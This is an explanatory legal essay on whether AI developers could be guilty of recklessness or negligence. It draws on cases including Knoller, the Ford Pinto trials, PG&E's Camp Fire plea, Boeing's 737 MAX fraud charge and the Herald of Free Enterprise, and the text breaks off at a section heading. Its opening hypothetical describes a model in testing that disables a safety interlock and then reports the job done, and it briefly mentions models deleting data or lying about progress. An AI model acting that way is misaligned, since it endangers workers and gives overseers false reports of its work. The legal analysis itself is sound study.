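# Recklessness standards for developers who deploy AI with foreseeable risks

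## Recklessness, negligence and how a company can be guilty of either

Recklessness, in law, means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk. In criminal law, both are forms of mens rea, the state of mind that an offence requires. Both let courts hold people responsible for harm that nobody intended. Prosecutors and injured families have used them for decades against companies, including carmakers, railways and an airline, and in the 2020s they began to use them against developers of artificial intelligence.

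Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, tests a new model before release by letting it run the control software of a simulated warehouse. In three runs out of a thousand, the model switches off a safety interlock that slows its work, then reports the job done. The testers write this down and a manager reads the note. The company releases the model anyway, and some months later a worker is killed when a customer's conveyor starts up while the worker is reaching into it.

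The testers found an alignment failure, in which a model pursues an aim or uses a method that its developer does not want. This model completed the task by a method its developer would have forbidden, which is different from misreading an instruction or making an arithmetic error. Nobody at the company wished the worker any harm, but a prosecutor would still have several offences to choose from, which differ mainly in what somebody at the company must have known.

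### The ladder of fault

American lawyers usually start from the Model Penal Code, a template statute completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. The drafters wanted legislatures to replace old words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. New Hampshire, for example, included all four in its *General Requirements of Culpability*. The provisions on fault have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022).

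Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which UMKC School of Law reproduces, defines the four terms. A person causes a death purposely if causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He causes it recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk and was not. Civil-law countries such as Italy divide the mental states between purpose and negligence differently. They recognize dolus eventualis, the lowest form of intent, in which a person foresees a harm as possible and accepts it.

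Scale makes the knowledge standard hard to apply to a software company. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 sessions and handles a million sessions a day, it will fail about ten times a day, and a developer that has measured the rate can be practically certain of it. Such cases are still argued under recklessness, the next level down, where the value of the activity counts. Read literally, the knowledge standard would seem to cover the developer, but it would also make a contractor guilty of murder for building enough towers to be sure that some worker will one day fall to their death, and prosecutors do not charge contractors that way.

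The prosecution must prove all four parts of recklessness. One is that the defendant was aware of the risk. A manager who never opened the test report was not aware of what it contained, even if it was easy to open. A manager who did read it may have understood only that the model "disables interlocks sometimes", without realizing that a person could be in the machine when that happened.

The risk must also be substantial. The Code sets no percentage but refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so a jury can weigh both how bad the harm would be and how likely it was. A three-in-a-thousand chance of crushing a worker may well be substantial, while the same chance of losing an invoice would not be.

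Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. The drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless, because the patient has no safer option. A developer would similarly point to the good its model does. The prosecutor's best reply is probably to leave that good undisputed and ask about less burdensome precautions the developer could have taken, such as a delay, a warning to customers, or a block on using the model with heavy machinery.

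Finally, disregarding the risk must be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the defendant's situation. If every frontier developer releases models with known failures of this kind, the defence will argue that its client followed normal industry practice. That argument has some force with a jury, but the standard under the Code is the conduct of a law-abiding person, which a whole industry can fail to meet.

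Negligence under the Code also requires a gross deviation, in this case in failing to notice the risk. The Code's "negligently" is therefore much closer to what other courts call gross negligence than to the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim. Gross negligence falls so far below the expected standard that the law treats it as deserving punishment. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough for a conviction under Section 2.02, but negligence is not.

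The levels match the Code's offences as follows.

| What the prosecution proves | Offence | Grade under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to kill, or knowledge that death is practically certain | Murder | First-degree felony |
| Recklessness showing extreme indifference to the value of human life | Murder | First-degree felony |
| Recklessness that causes a death | Manslaughter | Second-degree felony |
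| Negligence that causes a death | Negligent homicide | Third-degree felony |
| Recklessness that puts, or may put, someone in danger of death or serious injury | Reckless endangerment | Misdemeanour |

Recklessness can thus support a charge of either murder or manslaughter, and the wording of the murder provision, set out in Open Casebook's *Homicide*, does not fix the line between them. According to Open Textbooks' *Depraved Heart Murder* (2015), the answer often depends on the degree of recklessness and is left to the jury. For the older common-law version of the same murder offence, a teaching chart from UMKC School of Law suggests, as a rough guide, weighing the usefulness of the conduct against the size of the risk. Firing a gun into an occupied house has no use, whereas releasing a model that helps millions of people is very useful. This is one reason a murder charge against a developer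 is hard to imagine on facts like those of the warehouse. Reckless endangerment is a more realistic charge than its low grade suggests, because it requires no death or injury. A prosecutor could bring it over the release itself, given proof that the release put people in danger.

### Thirty incidents with two dogs

American lawyers often use *People v. Knoller* to teach conscious disregard. On 26 January 2001, two Presa Canario dogs belonging to Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, killed the couple's neighbour Diane Whipple in the hallway of a San Francisco apartment building. The Supreme Court of California reviewed what Knoller had been in a position to know. The dogs' previous keeper had told her that they had killed sheep and that one of them should be shot. A veterinarian had written to her that such animals would be "a liability in any household". In the months before the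 attack, the dogs got out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. One of them bit Noel's finger so badly that he needed surgery. Knoller had admitted in a letter that she lacked the strength to handle Bane, the larger dog.

Knoller testified at trial that she had no idea Bane would do such a thing. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder on a theory of implied malice, California's counterpart to the Code's extreme indifference. The trial judge ordered a new trial. He had no doubt that the couple knew the dogs would hurt somebody one day, but he was not satisfied that Knoller knew there was a high probability they would kill. The Court of Appeal reversed his order, holding that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough.

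In 2007 the Supreme Court of California rejected both tests. Implied malice requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. A defendant does not have to think death is likely, but awareness of only a risk of injury is not enough. The justices sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider. In 2008 that court let the murder conviction stand and sentenced Knoller to fifteen years to life.

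Under this ruling, the prosecution need not show that anyone at a developer expected a death, and a long run of earlier incidents can prove awareness even if the defendant denies it. But the awareness has to be of danger to life, and test results in which a model deletes data or lies about its progress prove foresight only of other problems. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI, draws the lesson that criminal liability may attach when decision makers know of specific dangers and fail to take reasonable steps. That is fair, but Knoller's warnings came from real bites and lunges, while much of what a developer knows before release comes from simulations. A defendant can argue, with some plausibility, that nobody knew whether the simulated results would carry over to the real world.

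Prosecutors never charged Noel with murder, although he had heard most of the same warnings and the trial judge thought him more to blame. The Supreme Court of California found nothing improper in that, because it was Knoller who chose to take the dog unmuzzled through the building that day. In a company, the equivalent choice is the decision to release the AI system.

### England: awareness, and an offence that does without it

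English law now takes a similar view of recklessness. From 1981, under the House of Lords' decision in *Caldwell*, a defendant could be reckless about a risk he had never noticed if it would have been obvious to a reasonable person. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who set light to some newspapers behind a shop and left them burning. The fire spread to the building and did about £1 million of damage. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases* records that everyone accepted that the boys had expected the papers to burn out on the concrete and had not appreciated the risk. Under the current test, as the CPS's *Criminal Damage* guidance gives it to prosecutors in England and Wales, a person is reckless about a result if he realises that it might happen and goes ahead anyway, when taking that risk is unreasonable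 given the circumstances he knows about.

This test is in one respect easier to meet than the American one, because it does not require a substantial risk or a gross deviation. Any risk the defendant was aware of is enough if taking it was unreasonable.

Critics feared that defendants would deny having thought of the risk. Lord Bingham answered in *R v G* that juries have common sense and will not believe such a denial when everything the defendant did and said at the time suggests that it is false. The High Court of Australia quoted this passage in *Banditt v The Queen* (2005). A company that keeps test records and internal messages has much of this evidence in writing.

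Manslaughter by gross negligence does not require awareness of the risk. In the leading case, John Adomako was the anaesthetist during an eye operation in 1987 when a tube came loose from the ventilator. According to Hachette Learning's *R v Adomako (1994)*, he failed to notice for six minutes. The patient died. Adomako's fault lay in not knowing of the danger, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction in 1994. The Lords held that the jury must decide whether the defendant breached a duty of care, whether the breach caused the death, and whether it was so bad that it should count as a crime.

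CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance sets out the limits that later judges have placed on this offence. Even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough" for a conviction. A reasonable person in the defendant's place must have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death, not just injury. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to carry out a routine examination that would have revealed a child's fatal condition. The judges held that an obvious risk is one that is clear at the time, and that a court may not take into account what the defendant would have learned by doing the job properly.

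Applied to AI, *Rose* may leave a developer that skips a safety test safer from this charge than one that runs the test, finds a fault and releases the model anyway. The judges partly recognised this problem and left room to convict someone who fails to act despite clear warnings. A developer that had seen the same fault in its earlier models would have had such warnings.

### What changes in a civil court

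A criminal court punishes on behalf of the public, and the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court mostly compensates the injured person or their family, who need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. Ordinary negligence is usually enough for compensation, so recklessness matters in a civil case because it can lead to consequences beyond compensation.

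"Reckless" also has different meanings in different areas of law. The High Court of Australia observed in *Banditt* that courts apply an objective standard when they use the word in the law of negligence. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, also from the American Law Institute, sets two requirements for civil recklessness. The defendant must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position, and the burden of taking the precaution must be so slight compared with the danger that failing to take it shows indifference. Our warehouse manager, who read that the model disables interlocks but never pictured a person in the machine, might lack the awareness needed for criminal recklessness and still be reckless under this definition. In a claim for deceit, being reckless means making a statement without any real belief that it is true.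 That could matter to a developer whose system card, the report it publishes with a model on its tests, abilities and known faults, contains an assurance that its own staff did not believe.

The chief consequence of civil recklessness is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. The plaintiff usually receives the money, but because the award works more like a fine than a repayment, many American states require stronger proof. In California, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, section 3294 of the Civil Code requires "clear and convincing evidence" of oppression, fraud or malice, a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one. Malice there includes despicable conduct carried on with a wilful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others, which is very close to criminal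 recklessness. The Constitution also limits the size of awards, and since the US Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), few awards of ten times the compensation or more can survive.

The same facts can therefore lead to different results in different courts. A test report might not be enough to convict a company of manslaughter but still justify punitive damages. If it doesn't justify those either, the company might still have to pay compensation for ordinary negligence.

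### Whose mind counts as the company's

A company has no mind, so it cannot itself be aware of anything. Under the Model Penal Code, "person" can include a corporation, but that alone does not establish what the corporation knew. Lawyers use rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's own. In the warehouse case, the testers knew of the fault, one manager had read about it, and the chief executive may never have heard of it. Each of the main attribution rules treats those facts differently.

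The broadest rule for holding a company guilty is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". In civil law it makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. American federal courts have also applied it to crimes since 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for illegal rebates that its employees had given. Even a junior employee's offence counts if he committed it within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. Under this rule an engineer's recklessness could become the developer's. However, homicide in the United States is mostly a matter for the states, and many of them use a narrower rule. Respondeat superior also normally requires one employee who is guilty of the whole offence, although some American courts have pooled what several employees knew. *AI Accountability from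 the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) discusses this approach as "collective scienter".

English common law attributes guilt to a company through its directing mind, a person senior enough to be, for legal purposes, the company itself. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Lord Reid called such a person "an embodiment of the company" whose guilt is the company's guilt. This rule blocked the manslaughter prosecution of a large train operator after a high-speed train from Swansea passed a red signal at Southall in September 1997 and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Two devices that might have stopped the train were switched off, and the driver was alone in the cab. The trial judge stopped the manslaughter case because prosecutors could not identify a guilty individual who embodied the company. The operator pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was fined £1.5 million. In *Attorney General's Reference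 No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal agreed with the judge. It held that prosecutors could prove gross negligence without proving anyone's state of mind, but still had to identify a person who had been grossly negligent and could not add together the smaller failures of several managers. Parliament replaced the rule for deaths with a corporate manslaughter statute in 2007, and from 2023 loosened it for other crimes, starting with economic ones.

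Section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code takes a middle course. For most serious offences, a corporation is guilty if its board, or a "high managerial agent" acting for it within the scope of his job, authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or anyone else with duties so responsible that one may fairly take his conduct to represent company policy. That could include a head of deployment, but certainly not a tester. A senior person who does nothing can still recklessly tolerate an offence if he is aware of a substantial risk that people below him are committing it and lets it continue without justification. The legal scholar Helen Stamp has argued, as CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* reports, that managers at Uber tolerated recklessness in this way in its self-driving tests. Under a similar rule in Canada, in force since 2004,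 a company can be guilty of a crime of negligence if the responsible senior officers departed markedly from the proper standard of care.

### Why the model has no guilty mind

None of these rules lets a court attribute a model's "decision" to the company as though the model were an employee. Petrin writes that existing law generally reserves the capacity to be an agent for humans and legal entities such as companies, and a model is neither. Authorities in Canada cannot charge a model with a crime for the same reason, as CIPPIC explains, and it could not stand trial or serve a sentence. The law treats it as a tool. Describing a model as pursuing an aim may help researchers predict its behaviour very well, but that does not make the model a legal person, and mens rea is a condition for blaming legal persons.

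The same rule stops a company from shifting blame to its software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer.

It is unclear whether some harms will then have no guilty party. Just Security raises the possibility that the unpredictability of generative AI shields its makers, since the people who would have to be aware of a risk may honestly not have been. Petrin expects such gaps to be rare, because harm can generally be traced to some failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. He identifies two possible gaps: harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require knowledge no human being or company had. Neither applies to the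 warehouse developer, because its testers saw the model switch off the interlock and wrote it down. Any dispute about foresight would concern who read the note, how senior they were, and whether they understood that someone could die.

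## Ford and PG&E, two American companies charged with homicide

Like the developer in the warehouse example, the Ford Motor Company in the early 1970s had its own test results showing the danger. Its engineers had crashed prototypes of a new small car, the Pinto, and found that the fuel tank could burst in a rear impact at little more than 20 miles an hour. An Indiana jury later acquitted Ford of homicide, while a California jury in a civil case awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The two juries decided different questions and saw different evidence.

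### The crash near Goshen

On 10 August 1978, Judy Ulrich, 18, was driving a 1973 Pinto on US Highway 33 near Goshen, Indiana, with her sister Lyn, 16, and their cousin Donna, 18. They had just stopped for petrol, and according to WRTV's *1980* (2020), Judy had slowed down to check the fuel cap when a Chevrolet van hit the car from behind. The Pinto caught fire, and all three died of their burns.

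A grand jury in Elkhart County indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide. Indiana's definition of recklessness, which resembles the Model Penal Code's, requires a conscious and unjustifiable disregard of possible harm and a "substantial deviation from acceptable standards of conduct". The maximum fine was only $30,000, but a conviction would have strengthened the claims of Pinto owners who were suing Ford for millions. Ford's defence team reportedly cost more than $1 million, according to *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*, which reprints press reports from 1980. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, had a trial budget of $20,000.

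Ford first tried, unsuccessfully, to have the indictment thrown out. Its lawyers argued that using criminal law against manufacturers would erase the distinction between civil wrongs and crimes, and that Congress should first consider such a large change. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1980 that Ford then had the trial moved about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac, arguing that it could not get a fair hearing in Elkhart.

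### Forty-one days

Ford had designed, built and sold the Ulrichs' car by 1973. Indiana's reckless homicide statute dated from 1977, and the version the prosecution relied on took effect on 1 July 1978. The US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct that was not a crime at the time. Cosentino therefore could not seek a conviction for the tank's design and had to argue that Ford had recklessly failed to recall the cars or warn their owners in the 41 days from 1 July to the crash.

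*The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) counts the 41 days from the recall, but Ford had announced the recall on 9 June, two months before the crash. A month before that announcement, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had told Ford that it considered the Pinto's fuel system defective. Ford disputed this but agreed to recall 1.5 million vehicles. The Ulrich family's recall notice arrived in 1979, after the crash.

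The timing gave Ford a good defence. A company already organising a recall can say it is acting on the risk, even if slowly. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) notes that under later federal law, failure to repair a car within sixty days counts as initial evidence of unreasonable delay. Forty-one days would fall within that limit. Cosentino had a better argument about warnings, since Ford could have warned owners before it had the parts for repairs.

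A frontier developer would find this defence harder to use if it ran the model on its own servers, because it could withdraw the model, or block its use with heavy machinery, within hours of deciding to. A developer that had let customers download the model would be closer to Ford's position, because it could warn them but not make them stop using their copies.

### What the Winamac jury heard

The trial opened on 7 January 1980. The main prosecution witness was Harley Copp, a former senior engineer at Ford. He testified that the Pinto's body could protect people in a rear collision at 40 to 50 miles an hour, but that Ford had designed the tank to withstand only 20 to save money.

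Ford's lead lawyer, James Neal, responded with testimony from Douglas Toms, a former head of NHTSA. Toms called the 1973 Pinto a "very conventional" car, no more likely to catch fire than other subcompacts of that year. Indiana defined recklessness partly as a substantial deviation from acceptable standards, so Ford could argue that it had not been reckless if other small cars had the same weakness.

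Neal also disputed what had caused the deaths. Levi Woodard, a hospital orderly, testified that Judy Ulrich spoke to him before she died. By his account, she said she had left the fuel cap on the roof, seen it fall off and turned back for it, and that the car was standing still when the van hit it. Seven prosecution witnesses supported the view that the Pinto was moving. The Pinto's speed mattered because a van hits a stationary car harder than one moving away from it, and a stronger tank might not have saved anyone in a harder collision. Ford also argued that if anyone was criminally responsible, it was the van's driver.

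The jury never saw much of what Ford had written about the risk. In February, Judge Harold Staffeldt said in open court that he had perhaps admitted a lot of evidence he should have kept out, and that an appeal court might overturn a conviction because of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reported that he then refused to admit several documents Cosentino considered crucial. His rulings largely confined the prosecution to the 1973 model, which excluded Ford's crash tests of the 1971 and 1972 Pintos.

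That was a serious loss because, to prove conscious disregard in the summer of 1978, Cosentino needed to show what Ford's managers knew by then, and the company had learned much of it before 1973. The date of the statute limited the conduct for which the jury could punish Ford, but it was not in itself a reason to exclude older evidence of foresight, since a company can still know in 1978 what its engineers reported in 1970.

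The jurors deliberated for 26 hours. Their first vote was eight to four for acquittal, and they told the judge several times that they could not agree. On 13 March 1980 they found Ford not guilty on all three counts. Some said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe but that the evidence was too weak to convict. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto*, jurors thought Ford had been negligent, which was not enough for a conviction under the statute.

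Just Security tells AI lawyers that the case was about executives who knew of a design flaw and disregarded it to save money, and takes the acquittal as a sign of how high the bar for recklessness is. That probably reads too much into the acquittal. The jurors judged Ford's conduct over 41 days of a recall, without seeing most of the documents, and their verdict binds no other court. Cosentino's more lasting achievement was getting a manufacturer tried for homicide over a defective product. *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002), based on interviews with 22 participants and observers, found that the case had a lasting influence despite its outcome.

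### The California jury that saw Ford's documents

*Grimshaw v. Ford* arose from an earlier crash. On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his entire body.

The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* was judging the Pinto's design and saw what Ford's engineers had reported, as the California Court of Appeal recounts in its 1981 opinion. In one test at 21 miles an hour, a bolt head on the casing of the rear axle gears punctured the tank of a production Pinto. In at least one test, fuel ran into the driver's compartment. A prototype modified with rubber bladders in the tank did not leak at 21 miles an hour, and cars with the tank moved above the axle passed at 31.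 The court noted that for $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision with a vehicle like the Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

One Ford report, exhibit 125, went before a product review meeting in April 1971. In it, engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to add a protective layer or a bladder to the tanks of all the affected models, and estimated that the delay would save $10.9 million. The report covered many Ford cars besides the Pinto and described the need for these parts as uncertain. But it showed that people senior enough to set policy had discussed the tests and the cost of the changes in the same meeting.

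The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive damages excessive, at 44 times the compensation, and ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw agreed to reduce them to $3.5 million. The Court of Appeal upheld the reduction in 1981, noting that the reduced award was tiny compared with Ford's net worth of $7.7 billion. The reduced award was about 0.05 percent of that net worth, ten times the percentage printed in the opinion.

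Ford argued on appeal that punitive damages required an intent to injure someone. The appeal judges held that conscious disregard of the probability of injury was enough, because a manufacturer might otherwise find it cheaper to pay compensation than to repair a defect. They agreed with Ford that the test should refer to probable rather than possible harm, since almost any design could be safer. The trial judge had used the word "possible" in instructing the jury, but the appeal judges decided that this had made no difference.

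The court also had to identify the people whose knowledge counted as Ford's. Two vice presidents, Harold MacDonald and Robert Alexander, had taken part in the decisions, and there was evidence that both knew of the test results. Two engineers also knew of the defects but had told Copp that they were powerless to change the design. The judges replied that someone with managerial authority had then made the decision. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company whose testers had no power to stop a release.

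*Grimshaw* is weaker evidence about Ford than its language suggests. The appeal judges had to read the record in the plaintiffs' favour and ask only whether a reasonable jury could have reached its verdict. They described the Pinto's bumper as flimsier than that of any other American car. At Winamac, however, a prosecution witness said under cross-examination that it was about the same as the bumpers on three rival models, adding, "I would say they were all bad." The trial judge in *Grimshaw* also refused Ford's request for the "clear and convincing evidence" standard, so the burden of proof was lower than it is now.

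### The memo about rollovers

The best-known Pinto document is an internal cost-benefit analysis. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had waited eight years to make the car safer because the analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, had found the changes unprofitable. In the version many people remember, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than repairing their cars.

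Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote a memo that put a dollar value on lives. They estimated that an $11 modification to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost about $137 million, almost three times the $49.5 million they calculated in benefits. The benefits came from avoiding 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each.

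Gary Schwartz, a law professor, examined the memo's history in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Its calculations concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered vehicles from every manufacturer. The $200,000 was NHTSA's estimate of what a death cost society, not a forecast of what Ford would pay in court. Ford prepared the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, to argue against a proposed federal regulation, so its managers could not have used it when they chose where to put the fuel tank.

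Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was unusually deadly. Mother Jones had attributed at least 500 burn deaths to it, while NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fire up to the middle of 1977. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites more of his figures. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate in 1975 was 8.7 percent below the subcompact average. But its rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire, the only kind of accident that mattered in court, was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. This comparison is uncertain, partly because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine at the back and its fuel tank at the front.

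These corrections weaken the case against Ford but don't defeat it. Schwartz himself supported the finding of liability, and exhibit 125 was a real proposal to save money by postponing protection for fuel tanks. An average safety record doesn't refute the allegation that Ford knew of a particular defect and declined a cheap repair. But in a criminal trial, that record is relevant to whether the risk was substantial and how far Ford had departed from normal practice.

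To show that a risk was justified, a developer has to compare the harm a model may do with the cost of preventing it. Two weeks before the *Grimshaw* case went to the jury, the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* that a manufacturer could defend a design by showing that its benefits outweighed its risks. Schwartz thought that many companies still avoided such analysis because jurors found it unconscionable. But a developer that destroyed its written analysis, or never wrote one, would also lose its best evidence that it took the risk seriously.

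### PG&E pleads guilty

Forty years after the Winamac trial, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility in the United States, admitted to homicide. On the morning of 8 November 2018, a hook on one of its transmission towers in Butte County, California, snapped in a windstorm. The live cable it held swung against the steel tower and threw sparks. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, most of them in the town of Paradise.

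On 16 June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one further felony, unlawfully starting the fire. Butte County District Attorney Mike Ramsey published a 92-page summary of the investigation the same day. His investigators concluded that the hook was nearly a century old and had worn through after decades of hanging in a windy canyon, KPBS reported. The summary accused PG&E of "a callous disregard" for the lives and property of residents and blamed a culture that put profits before safety. PG&E maintained that it valued public safety above all else.

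State utility regulators had already found that PG&E had long failed to inspect the tower at close range, despite signs of possible problems there, according to KQED's *State Probe Says PG&E Missed Deadly Flaw on Line* (2019). They traced the equipment failure to years of inadequate inspection and maintenance along the line.

Much less is public about what individual managers knew. Prosecutors considered charging some of them but decided they lacked the evidence, according to One News Page's *Profits over safety*. The grand jury had heard testimony for a year, but a court order in a lawsuit funded by PG&E later kept the jury's records sealed, ABC10 reported. In his summary, Ramsey said the company led "otherwise good people" down a destructive path. He was describing many small failures rather than one person who saw the worn hook and ignored it.

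California's law of involuntary manslaughter made that gap less important. The state has to prove criminal negligence, California's term for gross negligence, and the test is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the danger to life. Ford's prosecutors had to prove a conscious disregard of risk. If PG&E's prosecutors had needed to prove the same, its lawyers could have argued that nobody had examined the hook closely enough to know it was failing. Under a negligence standard, that failure was central to the case against the company. The English judges in *Rose* took a narrower view of what a missed examination could prove.

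Two other differences helped the prosecution in Butte County. PG&E had a duty to maintain its line until the morning of the fire, so no change in the law limited the case to a few weeks of conduct. The fire also started on PG&E's own equipment. Ford could blame the driver of a van and dispute the speed of the collision, but PG&E had no comparable outsider to blame for a hook that had been wearing for decades.

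A guilty plea also means that no jury tested the evidence. PG&E had reasons to plead guilty besides the strength of the case. It was in bankruptcy, was under pressure to settle with wildfire victims, and had a 2016 federal conviction for safety violations connected to a gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno. Because PG&E pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether a company can be guilty of manslaughter when prosecutors cannot identify any individual employee who is guilty. A court trying an AI developer would still have to answer that question.

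The punishment was a fine of at most $3.5 million, plus $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. The fine works out to a little over $41,000 for each manslaughter count. The punitive damages for one injured boy, Richard Grimshaw, were also $3.5 million, after the judge had cut them by 97 percent.

### Why prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with homicide.

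The charge concerned what two of Boeing's technical pilots had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decided how much training 737 MAX pilots would need. In 2016, one of them learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA had understood. According to the statement of facts that Boeing accepted, both men concealed this from the FAA. The FAA then left MCAS out of its training report, and airline manuals omitted it too.

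The offence was complete once the FAA had been deceived, so prosecutors did not have to prove that either of the two Boeing pilots foresaw a crash, or what caused the crashes. They had written evidence of deceit, including a message in which one pilot told the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". It was also easier to attribute the offence to Boeing, because under the broad federal rule the guilt of two employees was enough to make the company guilty. The Department accepted that senior management had not been involved, a concession that would have greatly helped the defence in a homicide case.

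The Department also had little choice, because federal manslaughter law applies only in limited places, such as federal land and aircraft under American jurisdiction. Foreign airlines operated both planes, and both crashed abroad. But the deception took place in the United States and targeted an American agency.

Boeing and the Department then negotiated three settlements. In 2021 the Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2024 it found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to improve its compliance programme, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. The third settlement, in May 2025, required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion and let it avoid prosecution. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, leaving Boeing without a conviction, although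 he did not believe the agreement served the public interest. Relatives of the dead challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court.

The families had faced a problem, since the charge named a government agency as the victim of the fraud. The Department at first denied that the passengers counted as crime victims, but O'Connor ruled in 2022 that they did, because they would not have died without the conspiracy.

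A frontier developer could face a similar charge if its staff hid a known alignment failure from a federal agency that was testing the model, even if the model never hurt anyone. But fraud requires proof of deliberate deception, and written messages do not always persuade a jury. Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, the pilot who had written about lying to the regulators, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

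## The Herald of Free Enterprise and Britain's corporate manslaughter law

PG&E's guilty plea left open whether a company can be guilty of manslaughter when prosecutors cannot identify a guilty employee. An English judge decided that question in 1990, in a case about a car ferry that had put to sea with its doors open. He ruled for the ferry company, and Parliament did not change the law until 2007.

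### Five earlier sailings with open doors

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who was supposed to check the doors, thought he had seen the assistant bosun going to close them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and under the company's standing orders he was to assume the ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem. As the ferry picked up speed, water poured onto the car deck, and the ship rolled over within minutes. The government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987), puts the death toll at 193. The official report, published that September, listed 188 confirmed deaths.

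The ferry belonged to Townsend Car Ferries, which P&O had just taken over and later renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover). Mr Justice Sheen's official inquiry established much of what people in the company had known. In October 1983 the assistant bosun of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had also fallen asleep, and the Pride had left Dover with its bow and stern doors open. Sheen heard of at least five such sailings by the company's ships. Managers knew about some of them but had not told the other captains.

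In June 1985 a captain of the Pride had also told head office that nothing on the bridge showed whether the doors were closed, and suggested indicator lights. The chief marine superintendent, Jeffrey Develin, circulated the suggestion for comment. One manager wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Another wondered whether the captains needed a light to tell them that the man on the doors was "awake and sober". When a captain asked again in October 1986, a manager replied that he could not see the need, since the seaman who closed the doors stood there and watched them close. The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

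These notes prove that managers had considered the possibility of a ship sailing with its doors open, but not that anyone had pictured it capsizing. The Pride had come to no harm in 1983, which could have misled a manager about the danger. A developer whose model has misbehaved several times without hurting anyone is in a similar position.

Sheen found serious fault with the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, but he placed the underlying faults higher up. The directors had not understood their responsibility for running the ships safely, and everyone in management shared the blame. The whole company, he wrote, was infected with "the disease of sloppiness". But these were the findings of a public inquiry, and prosecutors still had to prove that somebody had committed a crime.

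### The trial of P&O European Ferries

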